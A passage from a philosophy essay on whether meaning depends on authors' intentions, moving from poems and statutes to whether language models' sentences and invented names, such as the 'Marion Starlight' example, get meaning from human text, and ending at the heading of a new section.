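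The walker now wonders whether the sea is alive, Wordsworth's ghost haunts the waves, or the water made the marks by accident. Knapp and Michaels argue that accidental marks would only resemble words. She had taken the marks for a poem because she assumed, without noticing, that somebody had written them with a stick. Suppose a submarine then surfaces, scientists climb out, and one of them looks at the beach through binoculars and shouts that it worked. With this evidence of an author, she will probably decide that the marks are a poem after all, without changing her theory of meaning.

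Knapp and Michaels concluded that a text's meaning "is simply identical to the author's intended meaning" (quoted in Katz, 2023, *Presence in Language Learning Models*). On this account, what a text means depends only on its author, whose intention constitutes that meaning.

Knapp and Michaels criticised the literary theorist E. D. Hirsch, who like them equated meaning with the author's intention, for not taking the idea far enough. Hirsch pointed out that "My car ran out of gas" could describe a railway car rushing out of a cloud of argon. He thought the sentence had no definite meaning until we added a speaker's intention. Knapp and Michaels replied that we already assume a speaker when we take the marks for a sentence, so anything we add later is information about what that speaker intended.

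This is a good account of why the walker cares who made the marks, but it doesn't show that accidental marks have no meaning of any kind. She still knows what "She neither hears nor sees" means in English, whatever produced it. Mistakes are also a problem for the account. Suppose a man writing directions for a guest means to write "turn right at the church" but absent-mindedly writes "left". If meaning is just intention, his note means that the guest should turn right. But a guest who turns left has done what the man told her. Katz observes that Knapp and Michaels discuss what a text means but never what it says, and on their account the two differ in this note.

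Katz also asks which of a writer's intentions count. A student writing an essay intends first to complete the assignment and get a good grade, and she may argue whatever she thinks her teacher will like. Knapp and Michaels could answer that she still intends her sentences to mean something. The same distinction matters for legislators, who may vote for a bill's wording for reasons that have little to do with what it means.

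### Words that belong to the public

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, held that a poem "belongs to the public". They accepted that the poet causes the poem, since its words come "out of a head, not out of a hat", but denied that his plan is therefore the standard for judging it. They argued that readers can see the plan in the poem if the poet carried it out, and that if he didn't, anyone who looks for it in his letters is looking for something that never got into the poem.

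They were writing mainly about how to judge poems, but they treated interpretation in a similar way. They counted dictionaries, grammar and other literature as public evidence of what a poem means, and a poet's diary or conversation as private evidence. The special meanings that words had for an author or his circle were an intermediate kind, and they admitted that the boundaries between these kinds are not sharp.

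Wimsatt and Beardsley's main example is a stanza in which John Donne contrasts the "moving of th'earth", which brings harm and fear, with a greater but harmless trembling of the heavenly spheres. A critic who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy took the first movement to be the earth's motion round the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley argued that it was an earthquake. The earth goes round the sun smoothly and without stopping, but the people in the stanza reckon what the movement "did and meant", as if it were over. An earthquake is also a better contrast with the trembling of the spheres, because both are kinds of shaking.

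Suppose someone found a diary in which Donne wrote that he had been thinking of Copernicus. Knapp and Michaels would have to say that the stanza was about the earth's orbit all along. Wimsatt and Beardsley could say that it was still about an earthquake, unless the diary was also evidence of how people used the words. On their approach, the meaning depends on the many people, Donne among them, whose use of English gave the words their meaning.

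If conventions are enough for meaning, the marks on the beach mean what the same sentences would mean in a book. This doesn't make them a poem, and Wimsatt and Beardsley themselves thought that poems don't come into existence by accident.

But conventions often allow more than one meaning. The passenger who goes off to find a dog hasn't broken any rule of English. Wimsatt and Beardsley said that practical messages, unlike poems, succeed only if we correctly infer the intention behind them. So even if they were right about Donne, we can't simply apply their account to signs.

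### What a competent reader would conclude

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson defended hypothetical intentionalism, a view between these two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* defines it as the view that a work's meaning is the appropriate audience's best hypothesis about what the author intended, based on what was publicly known about the author and her work when she produced it. If well-informed readers of Donne's time would have concluded that he meant an earthquake, then the stanza means an earthquake, even if those readers would have been wrong about his intention.

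On this view, the meaning depends on readers, but not on whatever they happen to think, since real readers can be careless or know too little. As with the milder kind of interpretationism, the meaning depends on which hypothesis would be best, and perhaps nobody has ever thought of it. The author still matters, because facts about her are part of the evidence.

Actual intentionalists, who think the author's real intention fixes a text's meaning, object that it is arbitrary to ignore what an author says she meant. *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism* argues that this objection doesn't show that their view is better. The example of the directions suggests one reason to agree. If the man says at dinner that he meant "right", his guest learns what he intended, but that doesn't change what he told her to do.

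It is less clear what hypothetical intentionalists should say about the beach. When the walker had seen only one stanza, her best hypothesis was that somebody had written it. After the second wave, it might be that nobody had. If the meaning depended on her evidence, the first stanza would have lost its meaning when the second appeared, although nothing in the first had changed. Levinson could say that the appropriate reader knows how the marks came about. But if they came about by accident, there is no author to form hypotheses about, so on his account, as on Knapp and Michaels's, the marks don't mean what a poem means. Chu notes that Levinson also distinguished the intention to mean something from the intention to produce a certain kind of work, and a wave has neither.

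According to the encyclopedia, some theorists attribute the intention to a hypothetical author, whom the interpreter constructs from features of the work. The Italian novelist and critic Umberto Eco had a similar idea, the "intention of the work", which readers find by guessing at the author the whole text suggests. On such a view, the walker could treat the marks as a poem by someone mourning a woman's death, even if she knew the sea had made them. The intention would then be a way of describing how the words fit together for a competent reader, and it would belong to nobody.

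### Five hundred authors

It is harder to choose between these accounts when the text is a statute. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether companies could voluntarily run affirmative action programmes, although the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination "against any individual because of his race". Poslajko (2025) explains in *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* that the court allowed the programmes because it held that Congress had intended the act to help non-white Americans. The court therefore relied on an intention it ascribed to a body with more than 500 members.

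The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that Congress is a "they" and not an "it". Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, quote his remark that legislative intent is "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". His argument comes from social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' preferences. Suppose a parliament is considering dogs on escalators. It has three equally large groups, which rank the options like this:

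| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Carry dogs | No rule | Ban dogs |
| Group 2 | No rule | Ban dogs | Carry dogs |
| Group 3 | Ban dogs | Carry dogs | No rule |

Two of the three groups prefer carrying dogs to having no rule, two prefer no rule to a ban, and two prefer a ban to carrying. If parliament first chooses between no rule and a ban, no rule wins but then loses to carrying. If it first chooses between carrying and no rule, carrying wins but then loses to a ban. So the result depends on the order of the votes. The law that dogs must be carried doesn't show what the majority wanted most, because two thirds of the members preferred a ban.

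Collins and Tan mention further obstacles. Legislators often haven't read the whole bill or thought about what it means, and their compromises and strategic votes can hide what they want. Even if most legislators share an intention, one still has to explain why that intention is the legislature's.

Because of doubts like these, many lawyers have stopped looking for an intention. Manning (2015) describes how textualists, who think the search is hopeless, ask how a reasonable person would read the text. On this view, a statute's meaning depends on the language and a hypothetical reader, as in the accounts of Donne's stanza that set his diary aside. Manning adds that most of the textualists' rivals also doubt that anyone can find out what Congress decided in hard cases.

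### A plan that opponents share

The legal philosopher Richard Ekins replied that the sceptics refute only the idea that a legislature's intention is the sum of its members' intentions. According to Brand's review of Ekins's book, also titled *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, Ekins adapts Bratman's account of shared intention, in which people's plans fit together. On this account, every legislator, even one who hopes a bill will fail, has a standing intention that it should become law if it gets enough votes. The legislature then acts on "the plan that the bill sets out for the community", as Ekins puts it in a passage quoted in The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*.

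This is a good reply to the argument about dogs. All three groups accept the voting procedure, so they can all intend that whichever option wins should become law. Members who would have preferred a ban have still joined in making a law about carrying.

But judges usually want to know more than that. Suppose a blind passenger takes an escalator with a guide dog that is too heavy to carry, and the law doesn't mention guide dogs. The legislators' shared intention that the winning bill should become law doesn't settle whether the law applies to her. Collins and Tan report that, for Ekins, the plan's content is what a reasonable sole legislator who attended to the context would be likely to intend. They object that this imaginary legislator seems to have little to do with the real legislature. Ekins's account of what a statute means is therefore closer to Levinson's than to Knapp and Michaels's,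 even though he thinks that legislatures really have intentions.

Brand has a related worry about how Ekins works through difficult cases. Ekins's arguments seem to him like good legal reasoning of a general kind, and ascribing the conclusion to the legislature afterwards adds nothing. Brand suggests instead using the intention most widely shared among the legislators who voted for the bill and had thought about that kind of case. On this view, if none of those who voted for the bill had thought about guide dogs, the legislature had no intention about them. He points out that a single monarch could also fail to foresee a case, though she is less likely than an assembly to have conflicting views about it.

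Collins and Tan argue that a legislature can have an intention about something none of its members considered. They treat it as an agent with its own "rational point of view", a large set of connected commitments that it builds up over time. On their account, the intention behind a statute depends on how the statute fits with the legislature's other commitments. If parliament has passed several laws that require stations to be accessible to disabled people, it could therefore intend the dog law to exempt guide dogs even though no member thought of them.

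Poslajko replies that legislatures aren't complex enough to have attitudes of their own. One reason to share his doubt is that a legislature does little besides produce texts. When the village hall committee calls a builder, the call helps show what its members meant by "the roof". If parliament's use of "dog" is unclear, most of what we can consult is more legislation, which other people interpret and carry out. Collins and Tan could answer that a large body of laws considerably limits the possible interpretations, much as a chess computer's moves limit how we can interpret it. But the laws on accessible stations might fit equally well with exempting guide dogs and making the railway provide a lift, and then the legislature's point of view wouldn't settle the case.

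### What "the statute intends" could mean

If Collins and Tan are right, the intention behind a statute belongs to the legislature, not the statute, even though it may not be any individual legislator's intention. A legislature could have intentions without its laws having any, just as a person has intentions but her letters don't.

The constructivists, as Collins and Tan call them, think practices outside the legislature, such as judges' interpretations, partly determine a law's intention. Realists think the intention is settled when the bill passes and judges can only discover it. On the constructivist view, a judge who says the dog law intends to exempt guide dogs may be helping to make this true. Poslajko prefers an approach of this kind, or one that treats legislative intent as a fiction.

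Some statements about what Congress intends don't seem to be about particular legislators. In *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, Postell describes a view, championed by Justice Barrett, that Congress doesn't intend to hide grants of power to decide major questions. Judges can apply this view to a statute without asking what any legislator thought when voting for it. The view is partly a claim about how Congress usually behaves and partly a rule for reading statutes.

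A statute could have a function that none of its makers intended. Suppose some towns make passengers carry their dogs to protect the dogs' paws. The rule also moves people through the stations faster, and other towns copy it because their inspectors see that those stations run well, although nobody knows why. If a history of being kept for its effects is enough to give something a function, the rule now has the function of keeping people moving, whatever anyone meant by it. But the rule doesn't want people to hurry, just as the unit in the junk filter doesn't want to catch impostors. So "the statute intends" is either a claim about the statute's makers or interpreters, or it means "the statute has the function", which doesn't ascribe an attitude.

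### What Hamlet believes

Novels and plays contain many beliefs and intentions that belong to neither the author nor the text. In the play, Hamlet believes that his uncle Claudius murdered his father, although no such murder really took place and Shakespeare presumably never thought that one had. Wimsatt and Beardsley similarly thought that we should ascribe the thoughts in a poem, even a short lyric, to its speaker, and to the author only if we have biographical evidence.

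The truth about Hamlet still depends on people. Shakespeare wrote the lines in which Hamlet accuses Claudius, and their meaning depends partly on how English speakers used the words. Readers must also supply much that the play leaves out. No line mentions Hamlet's great-grandparents, but he surely has them in the story, because we assume that people in Denmark have ancestors unless the play suggests otherwise. Shakespeare may never have thought about them. *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism* otherwise defends Levinson's view but suggests that the view has difficulties with truth in fiction, and unstated facts like this may be one of them.

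Passing the lone-attitude test doesn't show that there is a believer. Hamlet's belief passes because nobody else needs to hold it, but there is no Hamlet outside the story to hold it.

Tuomela compares a company's beliefs with a character's. The comparison fits how people construct both, but a company's belief can lead its directors to hire real staff, while Hamlet's beliefs explain what he does only within the story. When an actor draws his sword on stage, we can explain this by saying that Hamlet wants revenge, but the actor draws it because he knows the script. If the scenery catches fire, the actor will run for the exit, whatever Hamlet wants. An actor who improvises is harder to separate from his character, because he has to work out what Hamlet would say to decide what to say himself. A chatbot that plays a character does this too, but without any obvious actor behind it.

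## Whether a language model's words get their meaning from human text

A language model learns its words from text by millions of people, but usually none of them wrote the sentences it produces. If the model itself means nothing by these sentences, they might have no more meaning than marks left by the sea on a beach, or they might get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text.

### Models as libraries

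The psychologist Alison Gopnik thought that people who argued about whether language models were intelligent or stupid were asking the wrong question. In a July 2022 essay in the *Wall Street Journal* (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023), she called the models "cultural technologies", like writing, print and libraries, because they pass information from one group of people to another. She wrote that asking whether GPT-3 knows about the world is like asking whether the University of California's library is intelligent.

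Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) developed this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They called discussing large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and compared the models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. Shalizi (2025), one of these colleagues, explains on his website that ideas can get from one mind to another only through something outside both, such as speech or a diagram. A cultural technology, in his sense, changes how this happens.

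On this view, saying that a model knows Burundi is south of Rwanda is like saying that a library knows it. The knowledge belongs to the people who found out where Burundi is and wrote it down, and the model gives us a new way to get at what they wrote. The model "knows" it in roughly the sense that the FBI knew what was in its agents' reports.

If List is right, some bureaucracies have beliefs of their own, so classing language models with bureaucracies as social technologies doesn't show that the models lack beliefs. Denying that they have beliefs requires a separate claim. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, includes that claim explicitly in its definition of "bibliotechnism", the view that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

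An obvious difficulty for bibliotechnism is that a language model, unlike a library, constantly writes sentences that nobody has written before. If the model doesn't mean anything by them, it is hard to see where their meaning could come from.

### From a photocopier to a language model

To answer this, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler machines. They use "token", as philosophers do, for a single occurrence of a word or sentence, so a page with "Shakespeare" written on it five times has five tokens of that name. (Engineers use "token" differently, for the word-parts that a model processes.) A token has basic meaning if an agent (something with beliefs, desires and intentions) produces it directly. Any other meaningful token has derivative meaning, which it gets through a causal link to tokens with basic meaning.

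Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between basic and derivative meaning differs from Searle's distinction. Searle would say the word "hamburger" on a menu has derived intentionality, but for Lederman and Mahowald it has basic meaning if a cook wrote it there. Only a copy of the menu would have derivative meaning.

If a page from a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Nobody meant to make the copy, and the photocopier has no beliefs about Shakespeare, so a particular instance of a word can have a meaning without anyone intending it.

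The next machine picks words one at a time, at random, from its training text and prints them. Each word is a copy of one that a person wrote, so it has derivative meaning, but the output is usually gibberish. If each word in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" made up a thousandth of the text, the machine would print that sentence about once in every 10<sup>15</sup> five-word attempts. Lederman and Mahowald think that even then the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because its words came together only by luck.

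A slightly better model chooses each word based only on the word before it. It might print "Shakespeare wrote plays", because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". But it chooses the last word without using the first, so it could just as well have printed "Shakespeare wrote software". Lederman and Mahowald accept that some of the model's short phrases may mean something, but they doubt that its longer sentences do.

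These two models lack what Lederman and Mahowald call "glue", something that makes separate words into a meaningful whole. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces any name in a sentence with another name from its training text. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, so it must mean something, even if nobody has ever thought it. The name "Plato" came from one piece of human text and the structure of the sentence from another.

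In a modern language model, the glue can't just be grammar, because sentences such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" are grammatical and still nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest intelligibility instead. A token is intelligible in English if somebody could understand a token of the same string of words in line with the conventions of English. They hold that a model's new sentences have derivative meaning if its output is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text. Their rough test for this consists of two questions:

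1. If the training text were intelligible, would the model reliably produce intelligible text?
2. If the training text were not intelligible, would the model reliably produce text that isn't intelligible either?

Modern models seem to pass. Nearly everything they write is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. The model that looks only at the previous word fails the first question because it produces a lot of nonsense even when trained on good text. Factual mistakes don't matter here. If a model writes that Shakespeare was born in 2023, the sentence is false, but anyone who reads English can understand it.

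It also doesn't matter what a machine has to detect to pass. A photocopier responds to light and dark patches, not to words, but it reliably turns pages of words into more pages of words.

If this account is right, what a model's sentence means doesn't depend on what anyone believes. "Plato was born in 1564" can mean that Plato was born in 1564 even though no author thinks he was and the program that printed the sentence has no thoughts.

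### Whether a model's sentences have literal meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject even this much. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words on a particular occasion have a literal meaning only if suitable intentions, and other attitudes such as beliefs about what the words mean, lie behind them.
2. Language models don't have suitable intentions.

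They conclude that what the models produce has no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean the equipment. But most people would say that her statement was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the other interpretation was easier for her listeners.

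Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions are needed for all words, not only ambiguous ones. Any string of sounds or letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words with one of them. "There is something in the boot", for example, is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. On their view, Sita can mean the animal by "bat" without thinking consciously about conventions, as long as she has a concept of the animal and a thought involving that concept leads her to say the word.

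But Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning, because the machine preserves the meaning Carson's intentions gave the book. So the first premise has to allow for intentions other than the machine's own. They then disagree with Lederman and Mahowald about whether a language model, which rearranges words instead of copying pages, preserves enough of what the people who wrote its training text meant.

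Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. A photocopied word has a single original, but the chatbot's training text contained "bat" both in books about caves and in reports of cricket matches.

A defender of derivative meaning could reply that these texts didn't contribute equally to the answer. The chatbot would probably not have given this answer if engineers had removed everything about the animal from the training text, while removing the cricket reports would have made little difference. So the word may be linked to the animal even if the chatbot intends nothing. This won't settle every case. If a chatbot writes, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," there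 may be no fact about who wore the glasses. But the sentence still means that one of the two did.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing out that software first breaks text into short, common strings of characters and gives each string a number. "Bat" gets the same number whatever it means. The same kind of network can also process brain scans or proteins, so nothing in it marks its input as language. Training only rewards the network for predicting the next string.

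The point about numbers holds only for the first step. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that a model starts with a generic list of numbers for each word-part, then revises it layer by layer using the surrounding text. After a few layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves has different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. They also warn that training a model to predict words doesn't show that predicting words is all it does. These points don't show that a model intends anything by "bat", but they make the way a model encodes words a weaker argument against such intentions than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suppose.

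Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use Lederman and Mahowald's test to argue against them. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and had still written exactly the same strings of words. The model would have learned the same weights and would give the same answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model is sensitive to statistical patterns that usually accompany intelligibility, but not to intelligibility itself.

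But although the example changes what the text means, speakers of English* could still understand it, and the same strings would still be intelligible in English. A photocopier would also fail this version of the test, since it makes the same marks whichever language the author spoke, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meanings. A copy of a book in English* means whatever the book meant in English*, and perhaps the model's sentences would likewise mean something in English*.

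If a language model's words get their meaning from human text, they are an example of how derivative meaning depends on people. By the changed-intentions test, their meaning would consist partly in facts about people who wrote other texts, often long before anyone built the model. That meaning would also survive if those people vanished, as the meaning of a letter does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why a chatbot's answers seem meaningful and teach us things. They say that we give the answers an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote them. If an ant happened to trace the sentence about the bat in the sand, Sita could read it in the same way. We take the chatbot's "bat" to mean the animal because that reading teaches us something true, while the other would make the answer obviously false. But the ant's trail has no connection with bats or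 with anyone who has written about them, so it would be true only by luck. People learn from chatbots because the answers depend on what other people have written, whether or not readers pretend anything.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism, but then raise a problem for it. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century and wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy. Starlight grew more and more paranoid, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed when the Terror ended. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

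The ordinary words in this answer could all have derivative meaning. But if the model did what it was asked, no one in its training text had used "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited that reference from anyone.

In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and describes them. Suppose it draws a boat, calls the mast "Tolly" and writes that Tolly leans to the left. If the mast actually leans to the right, the model seems to have written something false about the mast, which is hard to explain if "Tolly" doesn't refer to it. No human author can have referred to this mast, because it didn't exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

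According to a standard theory that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name begins when somebody intends to use it for a particular person or thing. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name from them, and the chain of users may stretch over centuries. Someone can join the chain knowing almost nothing about the person. If Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher, she has said something false about Peano, even if she has heard nothing else about him. But Kripke thought that she must intend the name to refer to the same person it does on the website. If she likes the sound of it and gives it to her pet, she starts a new chain.

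"Marion Starlight" also starts a new chain, so we need to know whose intention started it. The description doesn't completely settle whom the name refers to, because Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee and died on the same day as Robespierre, and much of the answer fits him. A person who had made up the name could tell us which man she meant, but a bibliotechnist can't say that the model meant either of them, so the reference has to come from some human being.

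### The people who rated the answers, and the person who asked

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the feedback people give during fine-tuning helps connect a model's words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training also write text that seems meaningful, and conjecture that such models could invent names well enough too.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees with them. He thinks it would be odd if a relatively minor stage of training determined whether a model's words have meaning, because earlier training accounts for most of what impresses us about the models. GPT-3 did better on a range of language tasks than older models that had received extra training for those tasks. This argument is less convincing, because a small late step can change what something means, as when a signature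 turns a draft into a contract. The better reason to reject the proposal is that text from a model trained without feedback already seems to mean something.

The name might instead get its reference from the intentions of the person who typed the request. He may have intended whatever name came back to refer to the person described. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a machine that sends random strings of words to the model and by chance sends the same request. No user intended anything in this case, but they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.

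It is hard to be confident about such a strange case. By their own account, a request formed by chance would mean nothing as a whole, so nobody would have asked the model for a name. Someone who thinks the user's intention matters could say that the model's answer would then refer to no one, and that it seems to refer to someone only because we are used to conversations in which someone has asked for a name.

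### The makers' purposes

A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that no one has ever thought about. The display still means that temperature, because the makers intended its digits to be read in a certain way. The makers of a chatbot might likewise intend any name it invents to refer to whatever it goes on to describe. Such a name could then refer to Robespierre even if none of the makers had ever thought about him.

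Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, defends a view of this kind. He describes an email from a bank that begins "Message for SAMUEL". He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, but the name in a given message refers to only one of them. Which one depends on who filled in a form and on the bank's general purposes, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. Similarly, Wheeler's thermostat displays the true statement that the temperature is 70.3 °F, although it has no intentions.

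Wheeler was replying to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who thinks that language models join the chains Kripke described. To join one, a human speaker must intend to use a name as others have. Koch argues that a model's design serves in place of this intention, because engineers build the model to use words as its training text does. Wheeler denies that the model receives these texts as meaningful sentences. On this view, the model receives them only as data about which words tend to follow which, just as a philosopher's books would be only data to someone counting how often philosophers write "and".

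The comparison isn't quite fair to Koch. Counting the word "and" gives a person a number, but a model uses "Peano" in sentences because people wrote about Peano. Wheeler also cites ChatGPT's statements about how it works, which he considers reliable because ChatGPT learned them from published descriptions of language models. Those descriptions would be better evidence.

On Wheeler's view, a model's words refer because its designers wanted a system that gives true and relevant answers, and they succeeded, so the words of an identical network that came together by accident in a swamp would mean nothing. He doesn't discuss invented names, but his account seems to cover them. He suggests that a model treats names somewhat like descriptions, so "Marion Starlight" could refer to whoever best fits what the model says about Starlight. That would probably be Robespierre, though with a few different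 details it would have been Saint-Just.

Lederman and Mahowald give a counterexample to any account on which a language model's words get their meaning from its makers. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable various sentences are, and another team builds an identical model to use as a chatbot. If meaning comes from the makers' purposes, only the second team's model writes anything meaningful, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd.

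Dennett's coin machine makes this less odd. Its state means "quarter" or "quarter-balboa" depending on what its owners want it for, and Wheeler could accept that the two models differ in the same way. But the machine's state has no meaning until somebody gives the machine a job, whereas the models' output consists of English words. If the first team's model printed "Plato was born in 1564", its words would come from human text just as the second model's would. So the makers' purposes don't seem necessary for ordinary words to have meaning, although they might still help give meaning to a name that isn't in the text.

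### What a reader could learn

According to Lederman and Mahowald, Cappelen and Dever's theory in *Making AI Intelligible* is that a token in a model's output can have a meaning because of how readers would understand it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the best option for a bibliotechnist who wants "Marion Starlight" to refer to somebody, since a reader can easily take the name to refer to Robespierre.

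A simple version of the theory would make too many things meaningful. Someone might write "Shakespeare was born in 1564" in the sand, and the wind might produce the same marks elsewhere. Readers would understand both the same way, but only the marks the person wrote seem to mean anything. Cappelen and Dever avoid this by saying that the right interpretation is the one that gives readers the most knowledge. The wind's marks are random, so no one can learn when Shakespeare was born by trusting them.

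Lederman and Mahowald then imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before it rains, and whose croak happens to sound like "rain". An English speaker could learn about tomorrow's weather by taking the croak for the English word. The croak indicates rain as smoke indicates fire, but the frog hasn't produced an English word, so the theory seems to give the wrong result.

Requiring that a word come from people's use of it would exclude the frog's croak, but it would also exclude "Marion Starlight", because nobody had used that name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald say that no one has yet found a rule that includes the name and excludes the croak, though they don't claim that the problem is insoluble.

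Another part of Cappelen and Dever's theory may help. They hold that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training (quoted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye). People observed Robespierre and wrote about him, historians repeated these accounts, and some of them ended up in the training text. If the model's statements about Marion Starlight came from those accounts, the name refers to Robespierre, even if the statements fit Saint-Just equally well. The frog's croak has no such history with the English word "rain", so the principle doesn't make the croak a word.

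This works less well for the mast. The model's information about Tolly came from a picture it had just drawn, not from its training, so Cappelen and Dever would have to extend their principle to what a model receives during a conversation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a common name such as Muhammad, which millions of people share, may have no single dominant source. If most of what a model has received under that name concerns a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. Wheeler's email suggests a reply. "SAMUEL" refers to the man who filled in the form, however many other Samuels appear in the bank's records, because the form is the source of that message. The source of the credit score is likewise one customer's file. But this reply makes reference depend on what led to a particular sentence, which is a different principle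 from the one Cappelen and Dever stated.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more basic objection is that most effects don't refer to their causes. A footprint, for example, doesn't refer to a foot. They don't discuss the novel reference problem, but on their view "Marion Starlight" can have only an ersatz meaning. A reader who guesses that it refers to Robespierre is pretending that somebody made up the name for him, and the guess is right or wrong only within that pretence. Their view avoids the problem because it implies that the name doesn't refer, but it also implies that the rest of the answer doesn't really mean anything.

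### Names in a public language

Grindrod thinks much of this debate relies on theories of how thoughts come to be about things, when it should use theories of how words do. He doubts that a model trained only to predict words meets the conditions for having thoughts about the world. But its words belong to a language that existed before it, and he argues that they may have a meaning even if the model has no mental states. People may have needed intentions to set up the conventions of English, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses an English word must have a suitable intention each time.

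Grindrod first adapts an account of names from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Each name has a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the person or thing named. Producers can add to this information because they deal directly with that person or thing, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the practice for "Aristotle", but we can still use the name to talk about him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every naming practice and producers of none. Evans thought that users of a name must also intend to take part in its practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

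Grindrod doesn't apply this to invented names, and it fits them badly. When the model first wrote "Marion Starlight", there was no practice of using that name for it to consume. Even if the model was drawing on the practice for "Robespierre" under a new label, something still has to attach that label to the old practice. The mast is a stranger case because the model made it and can go back over the characters and describe them, so with Tolly the model seems closer to a producer than Grindrod allows.

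His other account comes from Millikan. Speakers keep using a word because listeners respond to it in a way that suits them both, so the word has a history of being repeated for its effects. A new instance of the word has a meaning if that history helps to explain why someone or something produced it. The history doesn't explain the ant's trail, but Grindrod argues that it does explain a language model's words, because training in effect analysed when and why people use them. A model that looks only at the previous word has picked up much less of this, so his account and Lederman and Mahowald's nearly agree about which models produce meaningful words. Unlike them, he thinks a language model may use words meaningfully in its own right, as an ordinary speaker does, rather than copying them.

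Millikan's theory also suggests how a new name could have a function that no one intended. The name could get its function from a more general one, as the pattern on a chameleon's skin does. People have a general practice of introducing names, often by starting a story about someone under a new name, and the training text contains a huge number of examples. If that practice has the function of letting readers keep track of whatever a text describes, then a name it produces could have the function of standing for Robespierre, or for a mast, even though it has never done so before.

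On this account, the invented name still depends on the many people whose naming habits the model has picked up, though not on anyone who had Robespierre in mind when the name first appeared. Cappelen and Dever would say that whether it names Robespierre or Saint-Just could depend on which of them was the source of the model's statements.

Grindrod mentions another way to do without a speaker's intentions, the philosopher Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can help to settle what a word referred to. If the user asks whether Marion Starlight is Robespierre, the chatbot says yes, and both keep using the name for him, then perhaps it referred to him from the start. But this makes the reference depend on whether the conversation continues. If the user had closed the window after the first answer, no later use would have settled the reference, though the answer would have looked the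 same.

The philosopher Jessica Pepp suggests that the model itself might supply what is missing. According to Millière and Buckner, she thinks a new name may require only a primitive ability to have a particular object in mind, without full beliefs or intentions, and that a model might do this by processing its input and its own output. The suggestion is more plausible for the mast, which is in the conversation, than for Robespierre. It also goes beyond a theory of words, because having something in mind is already a little like thinking about it.

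### Doing without the name

Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a simpler response, which accepts that most of what a model writes has derivative meaning but denies that its invented names refer to anything. The drawback is that "Tolly leans to the left" would then not be a claim about the mast, even for a user who can see the picture and correct the mistake. A bibliotechnist could soften this by saying that the user gives the name its reference when he starts using it. The model would have supplied only a sound for him to use, as a random name generator does for a baby's parents.

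If language models have intentions, the problem disappears, because a model can then name a mast the way a sailor does. Interpretationists may think models do have intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald count the invented names as some evidence for this. The evidence is fairly weak as long as a theory like Millikan's could explain how a name can begin without an intention. Invented names are also only a small part of what a model writes. In the answer about Marion Starlight, "pamphlet" would mean pamphlet whether or not the model believed anyone had written one.

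## Whether AI systems have beliefs and aims of their own

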